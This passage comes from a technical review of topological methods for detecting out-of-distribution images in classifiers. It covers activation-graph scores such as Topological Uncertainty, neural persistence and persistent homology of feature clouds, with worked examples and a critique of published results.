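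A system in use meets all these cases at once. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments. Over more than four years, its users have sent pictures of things that are not monuments, ordinary buildings, blurred or rotated shots, monuments in other styles, and repetitive patterns meant to trick it. These inputs range in steps from far to near and call for different responses. A blurred photograph of a Gothic church needs to be retaken, whereas a building in an unsupported style may be the start of a new class.

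### A checklist for a near and far test

1. Write down which shifts the detector should flag. If it should accept known classes in a new style, put such images on the ID side of the test.
2. Define "near" before running any detector, and say whether it refers to meaning, appearance or confusion by a classifier. If possible, give a value such as CLP for each class instead of one label for a whole collection.
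3. Inspect the OOD images for known classes. If there are too many, inspect a random sample of at least 400 and publish the share that is contaminated. For scenes, have people check the labels on both sides.
4. Take at least one near set from the same source as the ID images, and crop, resize and compress everything in the same way.
5. Run the detectors on a few networks with random weights. A score far from 50% means that something other than learned classes separates the images.
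6. Choose settings on OOD images whose classes, and preferably whose source, do not appear in the test. Report any detector fitted on the test's own OOD classes separately.
7. Include new classes on familiar backgrounds, close relatives of known classes, and blank or corrupted images.
8. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD class, with MSP on the same network for comparison. State what data the network saw in pretraining, and repeat the training several times.
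9. If the test consists of pairs, run all of them in both directions, since one pair can be unusually easy and nearness is not symmetric.

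## Can the activity inside a network reveal that an image is unfamiliar?

MSP uses only a classifier's final probabilities. Two images can receive the same confident answer after activating quite different connections, and an activation graph records that difference. If unfamiliar images activate connections in unusual patterns, a detector could flag them even when the final probabilities look normal.

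In experiments, detectors based on activation graphs have distinguished some unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but most of these tests used small networks and compared the detectors with weak alternatives. Much of what the detectors measure seems to be how strongly an image activates the network, which can be measured without a graph.

### The first detectors looked for adversarial images

In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) built activation graphs to detect adversarial images. An adversarial image is an ordinary image that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. For example, a person still sees a handwritten 1, but the network classifies it as a 7. The object usually belongs to a known class, so detecting adversarial images is different from OOD detection, but both problems involve confident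 mistakes.

Their network had one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, in which every unit sends its output to every unit of the next layer. It classified the handwritten digits of MNIST with 98.7% accuracy. They built one activation graph of the whole network for each image. They ignored the sign of the edge weights because a strong inhibiting signal affects the next layer as much as a strong exciting one. They kept only the heaviest 1% of edges in each layer to limit computation.

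They then added these edges from heaviest to lightest and recorded the lifetime of each connected piece. The pieces with a lifetime above some threshold formed a subgraph of units and connections. One detector compared the units in this subgraph with those that training images of each digit usually activated. It flagged the image if the best match was a different digit from the network's answer. Another detector counted the edges in the subgraph, regardless of which units appeared, and flagged images with unusually many.

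Counting edges worked best, with 96.9% accuracy on 450 adversarial and 450 unaltered images, while matching units reached 86.4% at best. On another set of adversarial images, which had larger changes and which the network misclassified with more confidence, counting edges reached 98.4% and matching units 92.5%.

The accuracy of counting depended heavily on the lifetime threshold. It was 96.9% at a threshold of 0.1, 81.6% at 0.05 and 78.6% at 0.01. Gebhart and Schrater note that the difference in edge counts appears only near 0.1 for their network. They compared the thresholds on the test images, so the 96.9% figure is optimistic for a user who has to choose a threshold in advance. They also write that they cannot envision an attack that would do much damage to the method, even from someone who knew how it worked, but they did not test any attacks.

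They examined loops as well as connected pieces, but found the loops of little use. Edges between neighbouring layers never form triangles, so almost no loops fill in, and a loop's lifetime depends only on when it opened.

### Neural persistence uses the same tree without an image

In *Neural Persistence*, Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018) apply a similar calculation to the weights of a trained network. They divide the absolute value of each weight by the largest absolute value in the network, then find the maximum spanning tree of each layer. For each tree, they compute 1 − w for every scaled weight w and take the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers.

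For example, a layer with two sending and two receiving units might have learned weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 3. If 3 is the largest weight in the network, dividing the tree weights by it gives 1, 0.33 and 0.17. The layer's neural persistence is then √(0² + 0.67² + 0.83²), or about 1.07. Multiplying every weight in the network by ten leaves the neural persistence unchanged.

Rieck and colleagues proposed neural persistence as a signal for when to stop training. Training usually stops when results on a separate validation set no longer improve. Their rule stops training when neural persistence no longer grows, so the validation images can be used for training. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, this rule stopped training about half an epoch (half a pass through the training images) earlier than the usual one, averaged over 625 settings, and accuracy was 0.08 percentage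 points lower.

A trained network's neural persistence is the same for every image, so it cannot be used to flag unfamiliar ones. But its method of building a separate graph for each layer and summarising that graph by the weights of its spanning tree proved fast.

### Topological Uncertainty step by step

Lacombe and colleagues combined this layer-by-layer summary with the activation graph to create a score called Topological Uncertainty (TU). They took the edge weight from a later paper by Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*.

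1. Run the image through the trained network and record the output x(i) of every unit i.
2. Build one graph for each pair of neighbouring layers. The edge from unit i to unit j has the weight |W(i,j) · x(i)|, where W(i,j) is the learned weight of the connection.
3. Find the maximum spanning tree of each graph and sort its weights from largest to smallest. The number of weights, N, is always the number of units in the two layers minus one.
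4. Do the same in advance for the training images. Group them by the class that the network predicts, and average the sorted lists position by position. This gives one average list, m, for each class and layer.
5. For the new image, take the average lists of its predicted class and compute a distance D for each layer.
6. Average these distances over the L graphs, and flag the image if the result is too high.

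D = √( [ (w_1 − m_1)² + … + (w_N − m_N)² ] / N )

TU = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_L) / L

Lacombe and colleagues also describe a more exact version, which compares the new image with every training image of the predicted class and keeps the smallest distance. Using the averages instead requires much less storage.

Suppose the small layer from above has sending units 1 and 2 and receiving units A and B, and that the class average is 3, 2, 1.

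| Connection | Learned weight | Inputs (2, 1) | Inputs (0.5, 4) | Inputs (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 to B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 to A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 to B | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Sorted tree weights | | 3, 2, 1 | 12, 0.8, 0.5 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Distance from 3, 2, 1 | | 0 | 5.25 | 2.16 |

With inputs (2, 1), the edges of weight 3, 2 and 1 connect all four units, so the tree doesn't include the edge of weight 0.2. With inputs (0.5, 4), the second sending unit has the larger value instead of the first. The tree weights then differ from the average by 9, 1.2 and 0.5, and the distance is √((81 + 1.44 + 0.25) / 3), or about 5.25.

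Inputs (4, 2) have the same balance as (2, 1) but are twice as strong, and the distance is about 2.16. TU therefore depends on the size of the activations as well as their pattern. The distance can grow without limit as the inputs get stronger, but it reaches at most about 2.16 as they shrink to zero.

Sorting the weights discards which connections they came from. If all four learned weights were 1, inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) would both give the list 2, 2, 1, and the distance between the lists would be zero even though different units were active. Gebhart and Schrater had already noted that different subgraphs can produce similar persistence diagrams, which is why some of their detectors kept track of the units. The class averages in TU restore a little of this information, because the comparison changes with the predicted class.

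### TU on CIFAR-10

Lacombe and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared TU with MSP on four collections of images and two kinds of random noise.

| OOD set | MSP, AUROC | TU, AUROC | MSP, FPR95 | TU, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 25.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9% | 86.4% | 93.6% | 65.6% |
| SVHN | 27.6% | 65.8% | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| Textures | 32.6% | 57.3% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
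| Uniform noise | 31.8% | 80.2% | 91.5% | 59.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 18.8% |

TU did better than MSP on all six. But on textures it was only slightly better than guessing, and a threshold that kept 95% of the ID images also accepted about 90% of the textures.

MSP scored far below 50% on four of the sets. Its AUROC of 27.6% on SVHN means that in about 72% of pairs of one house number and one CIFAR-10 photograph, the network was more confident about the house number. A detector that flagged the most confident answers would have scored 72.4% on SVHN and 67.4% on textures, so on both sets the network's confidence separated the images better than TU did, but in the wrong direction. Nobody could use such a detector in practice, because it would score only 41.7% on MNIST.

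These MSP scores are also unusually low compared with the 91.1% that Regmi measured for CIFAR-10, probably because of the network used. According to the appendix, it was the convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial, which is much smaller and less accurate than the ResNets common in OOD research. TU's 65.8% on SVHN is therefore an improvement for a weak network, and it is unclear whether TU would help a good one. MSP was the only other detector in the comparison.

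How the images were prepared may explain part of the ranking. To make the MNIST digits fit the network's input, the researchers surrounded them with black pixels and copied the grey values into all three colour channels. Their Gaussian noise is close to a uniform grey, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The digits and the noise both differ from photographs in overall brightness or contrast, and TU is sensitive to such differences. TU barely detected the texture images, which were patches cut from real photographs.

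Lacombe and colleagues also report two figures for MSP that cannot both be right. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, they give MSP an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 64%. If a threshold keeps 95% of the ID images and rejects every OOD image, the detector ranks at least 95% of ID-OOD pairs correctly, so the AUROC must be at least 95%. They give TU an FPR95 of 5% and an AUROC of 98%, but because of the error in the MSP figures, it is unclear which detector was better in this test.

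TU did best on molecules represented as graphs, with AUROCs of 99.8% to 100%, compared with 1.1% to 31% for MSP. Some of these MSP figures have the same problem, since an FPR95 of 91.2% guarantees an AUROC of at least 8%.

Lacombe and colleagues also inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in MNIST test images. TU rose as the network's accuracy fell, while the network's confidence stayed close to 100%, which makes TU useful for monitoring. But most pixels in MNIST are black, so inverting random ones mostly adds white, and TU may have risen because the input was stronger. When the researchers blurred the images instead, the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

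### Neural persistence mostly measures the variance of the weights

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) asked what the spanning tree adds to simpler statistics. They started with single-layer networks. Among those trained on the same images, the log variance of the weights accounted for about 99% of the variation in neural persistence.

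For deeper networks, they shuffled the learned weights within a layer, which destroys any structure but keeps the variance, and computed neural persistence again. Beyond the first layer, it mostly changed by less than 0.02, about as much as it varies between training runs that start from different random weights. Statistical tests found a difference in 60 of 72 cases for first layers and in none of the later layers. The variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. Using the variance, training ran two epochs longer on average and reached slightly better accuracy.

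This criticism does not directly apply to TU. A network uses the same learned weights for every image, so the variance of those weights cannot distinguish one image from another, and only the activations can.

But a step in the proof by Girrbach and colleagues shows what TU measures. The maximum spanning tree always contains the heaviest edge of every unit. When edges enter from heaviest to lightest, the first edge to reach a unit finds it still on its own, so that edge always joins two separate pieces. In an activation graph, the heaviest edge from sending unit i has the weight

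|x(i)| × (largest |W(i,j)| over all receiving units j)

The second factor is fixed once the network is trained, so for every sending unit the tree contains one weight equal to the unit's activation times a constant. In the worked example, these weights are 3 and 2, and only the weight of 1 depends on how the pieces connect.

In many layers such weights make up most of the tree. If 784 pixels feed into 64 units, the tree has 847 edges, and 784 of them (93%) are of this kind. In that layer TU mostly compares sorted lists of pixel brightnesses, each multiplied by a constant. A detector could compute and sort these numbers without building a graph. Neither Lacombe and colleagues nor Girrbach and colleagues test such a detector, although the comparison would be informative and easy to run.

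### Removing the effect of size

Girrbach and colleagues tested a version of TU that is less sensitive to size. They subtract the mean from each layer's edge weights and divide by the standard deviation. In the worked example, inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2) then produce the same edge weights.

They also propose a measure, deep graph persistence, which connects the network's inputs directly to its outputs. A path through the network is as strong as its weakest edge, and each input–output pair's weight is the strength of its strongest path. If one path has edges of 5 and 1 and another has edges of 2 and 3, the pair gets a weight of 2. The method builds a single spanning tree from these weights, so it also captures how the layers work together.

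To study covariate shift, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, then corrupted test images of the same digits. A statistical test compared a batch of corrupted images with a batch of clean ones. For TU and deep graph persistence, the test used each image's distances from all ten class averages. The table shows how often the test detected a batch of 100 corrupted images. The softmax column shows results for the same test applied to the network's ten class probabilities.

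| Corruption | Softmax | TU | TU, standardised | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 7.2% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.0% | 37.2% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| Uniform noise | 47.8% | 21.3% | 57.8% | 64.7% |
| Pixels set to black | 66.8% | 62.3% | 58.3% | 58.1% |

Standardising doubled the detection rate for Gaussian noise and nearly tripled it for uniform noise, evidently because the size of the activations had been hiding more useful differences. It made TU slightly worse when pixels were set to black. This change weakens the input, so the size of the activations was informative, and standardising removed it.

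Ordinary TU did worse than the class probabilities on both kinds of noise, which makes Lacombe and colleagues' comparison with MSP look less general. But on CIFAR-10, TU did better than the probabilities for three of the four corruptions. Deep graph persistence did best on most combinations of dataset and corruption, but Girrbach and colleagues note that it was worse than the other methods at detecting rotated or enlarged images. None of these tests included a new class, so they provide little evidence about semantic shift.

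### Predictive topological uncertainty for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over possible values for each learned weight, rather than the single value an ordinary network has. Sampling the weights several times gives slightly different networks, and the more their predictions for an image differ, the less certain the prediction is. Yeh and Yang apply this idea to activation graphs and call the result predictive topological uncertainty (pTU).

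For each image, they draw 30 sets of weights and compute the sorted tree weights of every layer for each draw. They then calculate how much these lists vary:

pTU = average over layers of [ average over draws of (squared distance between the draw's list and the mean list) ]

For example, if two draws give the lists 3, 2, 1 and 5, 2, 1, the mean list is 4, 2, 1. Each draw differs from the mean by 1 in one position, so the variance of that layer is 1. pTU measures how much an image's list changes when the network's weights change. It uses no class averages, unlike TU, which measures how far the list is from that of the image's predicted class. pTU still depends on the size of the activations, because doubling those that enter a layer doubles every tree weight and multiplies the variance by four.

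Yeh and Yang do not set a threshold for individual images. They use a permutation test to compare two sets:

1. Compute the pTU of every image in a reference set and in a new set.
2. Sort both lists of scores and measure the distance between them, position by position.
3. Mix all the scores, divide them at random into two new lists, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the real one.

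If the p-value is below 0.05, they conclude that the new set is OOD. Their main experiment used three networks, each trained on one collection and tested on four.

| New set | p-value, network trained on SVHN | p-value, network trained on MNIST | p-value, network trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 |
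| SVHN | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

According to this table, the test detected all nine OOD sets and raised no false alarm. Yet Yeh and Yang write that it failed to detect CIFAR-10 with the network trained on SVHN. They attribute the failure to that network's low accuracy (70.36%), which they think means that it activated too few units. But the p-value in the table is 0.026, which is below their limit and is starred as significant, so either the number or the explanation must be wrong.

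Comparing Fashion-MNIST with itself gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A valid test produces a value this low about once in nineteen such comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. Measuring the false alarm rate would require repeating the comparison many times with fresh samples of familiar images.

The experiment was also small and easy. The networks had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and ten outputs. All images were greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels, including those from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are normally in colour. The collections differ so much that average brightness might also separate them. Yeh and Yang do not compare pTU with any other method. They designed their test for covariate shift, but only SVHN and MNIST, which both show digits, come close to a pure case, because the other pairs also differ in their classes.

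A low p-value shows that two sets of images differ, but not by how much. With enough images, the test can detect a difference in average pTU that is too small to help judge a single image. The test could help an operator check each day's images for a change in the camera or the surroundings. It cannot identify which object ahead of a car is unfamiliar, and a few strange images in a large batch might not change the result.

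Yeh and Yang also describe pTU as insensitive to the network's architecture, but in their comparison of seven networks the scores spread more widely as the number of layers increased, so scores from different networks are not directly comparable. Loops, which they believe impossible in such graphs, are very common. The first layer of their main networks has 50,176 connections, of which the tree uses 847, and each of the other 49,329 closes a loop. Gebhart and Schrater's observation that such loops almost never fill in is a better reason to leave them out.

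### Convolutional layers, skip connections and cost

Nearly all the graphs so far come from small or fully connected networks. Modern image classifiers are larger and often have convolutional layers, which need an extra step to convert into a graph. A convolutional filter uses the same few weights at every position in the image. Each position becomes a separate unit in the graph, with edges to the pixels the filter covers there. A 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 image has four positions with four edges each, so the graph has 16 of the 36 possible edges. Gebhart and colleagues describe this conversion and a similar one for max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area.

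Defining the graph is easier than using it. Rieck and colleagues extended neural persistence to convolutional layers but found that their stopping rule would need more work for those layers. Lacombe and colleagues present TU as a way to examine the whole network instead of only its final layer. But in their convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used only the last two layers, which are fully connected.

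ResNets pose another difficulty because their skip connections add the output of one layer to the output of a later layer. Datta and colleagues point out that graphs that each cover two neighbouring layers cannot capture interactions between layers further apart. TU built from such graphs would leave out part of the path an image takes through a ResNet.

The computing time grows with the number of connections. On a laptop processor, Lacombe and colleagues needed up to 0.9 seconds to build the graph of one 784 × 512 layer, and about 0.03 seconds to extract its tree. Most of that time is due to the software, and they expect that a better implementation would be much faster. But even the small network of Gebhart and Schrater had a layer with 25.7 million connections, 64 times as many. At the same rate, that layer alone would take nearly a minute per image. MSP needs almost no computation beyond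 the classification itself. Girrbach and colleagues tested their standardised version of TU only on MNIST because TU was too slow to compute for many images.

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, reduced the cost by choosing the edges in advance. Large networks have many more weights than they need. The researchers suspected that ordinary images mainly use the connections that training has strengthened, while adversarial images also use the neglected ones, which they call under-optimized edges. To find these edges, they compute

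|weight after training| − |weight before training|

for every connection and keep a fixed share of those with the smallest values. The choice does not depend on the image. They then build a single graph, in which they can include skip connections, and compare its persistence diagrams with those of other images. The computing time grows in proportion to the share of edges that they keep.

For three of the four networks tested, this method detected adversarial images with a higher AUROC than a Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on local intrinsic dimension, which estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a point. Two of the networks were ResNets, and the results were about equal for the one trained on CIFAR-10.

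Goibert and colleagues also gave a classifier the raw weights of the same edges, without any topology. This simpler method could compete with the two established detectors only on the smaller networks, and the persistence diagrams did better overall. This comparison is the most direct evidence that how active connections join up contains information beyond their individual strengths. However, it used adversarial images, so it does not show that the same edges would reveal a new class. The method also requires the weights from before training, which people who download a finished network usually do not have.

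## Do unfamiliar images form a different shape in feature space?

Each activation graph describes a single image. A detector could instead compare the cloud of feature vectors from a new group of images with the cloud from familiar images. In the main experiment on this question, the features of OOD images lay farther apart than those of ID images, but it is less clear whether they formed a different shape.

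### What happens to a class from layer to layer

The idea comes from work on how networks classify familiar data. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) followed classes of data through trained networks and counted the connected pieces, loops and cavities after each layer. Most of the data were artificial, so the researchers knew the right counts in advance. In one set, the first class fills nine separate discs and the second fills the area around them. In another, nine rings of one class interlock with nine rings of the other. They trained at least 30 networks for each combination of data and architecture, until the networks made no mistakes on the training data and almost none on new data. Nearly every time, each class ended up as one connected piece without holes.

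They measured this in four steps:

1. Join each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 14 for the discs and 35 for the rings.
2. Define the distance between two points as the smallest number of edges on a path between them, however long those edges are.
3. Build the Vietoris–Rips complex at a scale of 2.5, which groups points that are at most two edges apart. They chose k and the scale so that the counts were correct for the original data.
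4. Count the pieces, loops and cavities after every layer, with the same k and the same scale.

The second step makes the measurement independent of scale. If a layer doubles all distances, every point keeps the same neighbours, so the counts do not change. Naitzat and colleagues wanted this property because layers stretch some regions and shrink others.

They also tested real images, using a network with ten layers of ten units that learned to separate handwritten zeros in MNIST from the other digits. For each of three kinds of unit, the table gives the total number of pieces, loops and cavities for the zeros at a scale of 1.5.

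| Kind of unit | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh (a smooth curve) | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU units simplified the class fastest because they can map a whole region of inputs to a single point. But at a scale of 3.5, the total was already 1 for the unprocessed images, so there was nothing to simplify. Nobody knows the right scale for real images, so a class can only be called simple at a chosen scale.

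In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) questions whether these counts describe topology at all. A network merges two parts of the data only if it gives points in both exactly the same output. Beshkov searched for such points with linear programming and counted the holes left in the original data after joining them. On the artificial data of Naitzat and colleagues, the count from persistent homology again dropped quickly in the early layers, while the exact count fell much more slowly. The early layers seem to fold the data so that separate parts come close together without merging. In one of Beshkov's examples, persistent homology counted a loop in a curve whose ends were close but did not meet.

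A detector can work even if its score doesn't capture real topology, as long as the score separates ID from OOD images. But if the score mainly reflects which points are close together, a simple distance measure might work as well.

### Average lifetimes in groups of up to 150 images

Datta and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, published the first detailed test with OOD images in January 2025. They asked whether the simplification also occurs in a realistic network, and whether it extends to images from outside the training distribution. Their procedure was:

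1. Train a ResNet18 on one collection, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Run test images from that collection and images from another collection through the network, and record the 512 features of each image.
3. Draw a random sample of up to 150 images from one collection, and compute the persistence diagram of their feature vectors for connected pieces (H0) and loops (H1).
4. Record the average and the maximum lifetime.
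5. Repeat the sampling 50,000 times and report a 95% interval for each measure.

The average H0 lifetime separated the collections well.

| Network trained on | ID test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.529 to 1.719 | CIFAR-100: 2.272 to 2.460 |
| MNIST | 0.996 to 1.113 | EMNIST: 1.303 to 1.460 |

The midpoint of the interval is 46% higher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, and 31% higher for EMNIST than for MNIST. The intervals presumably show how much individual samples vary, because an interval for the overall mean would be far narrower after 50,000 repetitions. If so, one could nearly always tell from a single sample which collection it came from. This is a good result because neither test is easy, since most of CIFAR-100 counts as near-OOD and EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters in the same style.

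The maximum lifetime and the lifetimes of loops separated the collections poorly. The maximum depends on a single edge, so one unusual image can change it. Loops are also fragile, because a single outlier can create a false feature or fill in a real hole (*A Robust Persistent Homology*, 2025). In addition, 150 points are very few for a space with 512 dimensions. In *TGO-IV*, Kapil and Upla (2026) worked with 197 points in 384 dimensions and warn that such sparse clouds do not faithfully reconstruct the underlying shape.

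The average H0 lifetime also falls as the sample grows, because more points in the same region have closer neighbours. For points that fill a d-dimensional region, it falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points. Going from 25 to 150 points shortens the average by about 59% in two dimensions and 16% in ten. Two groups are therefore comparable only if they contain the same number of images.

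### Is it shape, spread or the number of classes?

The average H0 lifetime is the average edge length of a minimum spanning tree, so it depends on both how the points are arranged and how spread out they are. Three sets of four points on a line illustrate this.

| Points | H0 lifetimes | Average | Lifetimes divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |
| 0, 3, 6, 18 | 3, 3, 12 | 6 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |
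| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

The points 0, 3, 6, 18 are an enlarged copy of 0, 1, 2, 6. Both sets have three points close together and one apart, but the average for the enlarged set is three times as large. The evenly spaced set has no outlier, yet its average equals that of 0, 1, 2, 6. The average therefore changes with scale and can be the same for different arrangements.

Naitzat and colleagues use a distance that gives every edge a length of one, so if the neighbour graph of a sample is connected, all the finite H0 lifetimes are 1. The measure that worked best for Datta and colleagues would then be the same for ID and OOD images. Short lifetimes mean that points are close together, while Naitzat and colleagues counted pieces on a scale that ignores size, so the result of Datta and colleagues does not simply extend the earlier finding to new images.

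The tree may not be necessary, because the average distance to the nearest neighbour should behave much like the average lifetime. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree contains every edge between a point and its nearest neighbour. Two points can share such an edge, so for 150 points these edges make up at least 75 of the tree's 149.

The number of classes could also explain part of the difference. A random sample of 150 CIFAR-10 images has about 15 from each class, whereas a CIFAR-100 sample of the same size covers about 78 classes, mostly with one or two images each. Suppose the network gathers every class into a tight cluster, including classes it never learned, with edges of length 1 inside clusters and length 5 between them.

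- With 10 clusters, the tree has 140 short edges and 9 long ones, and the average is 1.24.
- With 78 clusters, it has 72 short edges and 77 long ones, and the average is 3.07.

The OOD average is more than twice as high here, although the network processes known and unknown classes in the same way. The maximum lifetime is 5 in both cases, which fits the finding that maximum lifetimes separated the collections poorly. If the cloud were only larger, the maximum and the loops would lengthen by the same percentage as the average, which fits that finding less well. But those measures may vary too much between samples to show a difference.

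Three controls would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Equal numbers of classes.** Draw the OOD sample from only ten CIFAR-100 classes, with 15 images of each.
- **Equal spread.** Divide all distances in a sample by their median before computing lifetimes. If the difference disappears, it was one of spread.
- **No tree.** Compute the average nearest-neighbour distance on the same samples. If it separates them equally well, persistent homology adds nothing useful.

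Researchers should combine the first two, because rescaling would not remove the effect of the number of classes. In the example with clusters, most pairs of points are in different clusters in both samples, so the median distance is about the same. Another option is to scale every feature vector to length 1. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) does this and also builds a separate neighbour graph for each class, which keeps the number of classes from affecting the result. However, it uses the graphs for a different purpose, to choose which saved version of a network is likely to stay accurate on shifted data. Equal lengths remove only part of the spread, because vectors can still point in more or less similar directions.

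### Groups that mix familiar and unfamiliar images

Even if the controls confirmed a difference in shape, the argument from simple shapes would justify only a limited conclusion. If every wholly familiar set has a simple shape, then a set with a complex shape contains at least one OOD image, but the rest may be familiar. Unfamiliar sets can also have simple shapes. For example, a covered camera produces black images with identical features, so all the set's lifetimes are zero. A detector that flags only long lifetimes would rate this set as more familiar than any real set of test images.

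Sets of familiar images can also differ from one another. A motorway camera may record almost nothing but cars for an hour, and one known class alone should have shorter lifetimes than ten together. A useful threshold would have to allow for such changes, but the published intervals come from random samples of whole collections.

A few OOD images in a large group are hard to detect. Suppose a sample of 150 CIFAR-10 images contains one OOD image at a distance of 5 from its nearest neighbour. The tree gets one long edge, and the average lifetime rises by only about 0.02, while the interval for ordinary samples is 0.19 wide. If the average rose in proportion to the share of OOD images, about 19 of the 150 would have to come from CIFAR-100 before a typical mixed sample reached the top of the CIFAR-10 interval. The relationship may not be linear, and Datta and colleagues' intervals don't show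 whether it is, because they are for separate collections.

Adversarial images provide some evidence that unfamiliar images form a different shape in feature space. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared feature space. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two topological scores of a group of images changed steadily as the share of adversarial images increased. One score is based on total persistence, the sum of the lifetimes. The method then passes the group's score back to the individual images using back-propagation, the calculation networks use to learn. Adding this information to an existing test for whether two groups differ improved its detection of adversarial images. The same approach could show which images contribute most to a mixed group's score, but it would need to be tested on new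 classes.

### Scoring one image against a reference set

A system usually has to accept or reject one image at a time. The obvious way to do this with persistent homology is to keep a reference set of ID features, add the new image's features and measure how much the persistence diagram changes.

The stability theorem bounds how much adding a new image can change the diagram. *Topological Periodicity Test (TopPT) via Confidence Bound of Time-Delay Embeddings* (2025) gives the bound as the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, here the reference set with and without the new image. This is the farthest that any point in one set lies from the other. Since the sets differ only by the new image, it equals the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. (Some definitions of scale double the bound.) A large change in the diagram therefore requires a large nearest-neighbour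 distance, but a large distance does not guarantee a large change.

For example, let the reference set be 0, 1, 2 and 6, with lifetimes that add up to 6.

| New point | Distance to nearest neighbour | New lifetimes | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1, 1, 4, 6 | +6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 3.5 | 0 |

The total lifetime detects the point at 12, but it is the same for the point in the middle of the gap as for the one close to 2. A network might well place an unfamiliar image between two known classes, and a nearest-neighbour detector would be more likely to detect it there. A score based on all the lifetimes would reflect the split of the lifetime of 4 into two, but there would still need to be evidence that this information is more useful than the distance itself.

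Loops offer a clearer case for topology. Suppose many reference points lie on a circle of radius 1. The loop they form vanishes at a threshold of about 1.73. A new point in the centre is at distance 1 from all the others, so triangles fill the circle at threshold 1 and the loop vanishes earlier. However, the new point's nearest-neighbour distance of 1 would also stand out if the points on the circle are close together. The reference set would also need to contain such a loop, which seems less likely if training tends to remove holes.

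Another option is a cross-persistence diagram, which describes how two point clouds relate. *The Density of Cross-Persistence Diagrams and Its Applications* (2026) explains these diagrams and develops statistical tools for telling clouds apart. A common construction sets all distances within the reference cloud to zero, so that only the new points have to be joined to it. This captures where a group of new images lies relative to the training data, which an ordinary diagram ignores. With only one new image, however, the H0 part contains a single lifetime, which is again the distance to the nearest neighbour.

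*Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* uses persistent homology to give each point a score, called Euclidicity. The score measures how much the point's neighbourhood differs from flat space, for example where two surfaces cross. A high score does not necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar, because an ID image could also have one if it lies where two classes meet.

### Single-image methods and Mapper since 2025

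None of these studies tests the direct version, in which one image is added to a reference set of feature vectors and the change in persistence is the OOD score. The closest recent detector, *TopoAD* (2026), uses the activation maps of a ResNet-18 instead of a cloud of feature vectors. These maps are grids that show where in the image each filter responds. *TopoAD* raises a threshold over each grid in 32 steps. At each step, it counts the connected regions above the threshold and subtracts the number of holes in them, which gives the Euler characteristic. The median over all grids in a layer produces one curve, and a small network combines the curves of three layers with the energy score, a measure of confidence computed from the class scores.

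With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, *TopoAD*-Gated reached an AUROC of 90.0% on Textures, compared with 87.7% for a nearest-neighbour detector. On SVHN it was slightly worse, with 87.0% against 88.8%. *TopoAD* had an advantage in this comparison, because its small network had trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images as examples of OOD data. A simpler version that reduces each curve to its average, leaving only three topological numbers per image, still reached 89.7% on Textures. The share of land at each water level requires no topology, so it would be worth testing whether it works equally well.

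Other single-image methods have different aims. Kapil and Upla study how a vision transformer processes a picture by treating the 197 vectors it computes, one for each of 196 patches and one for the whole image, as a point cloud. They do not test OOD detection. *Learning Topology-Aware Representations via Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) applies persistent homology to pixel grids to mark anomalous regions within an image.

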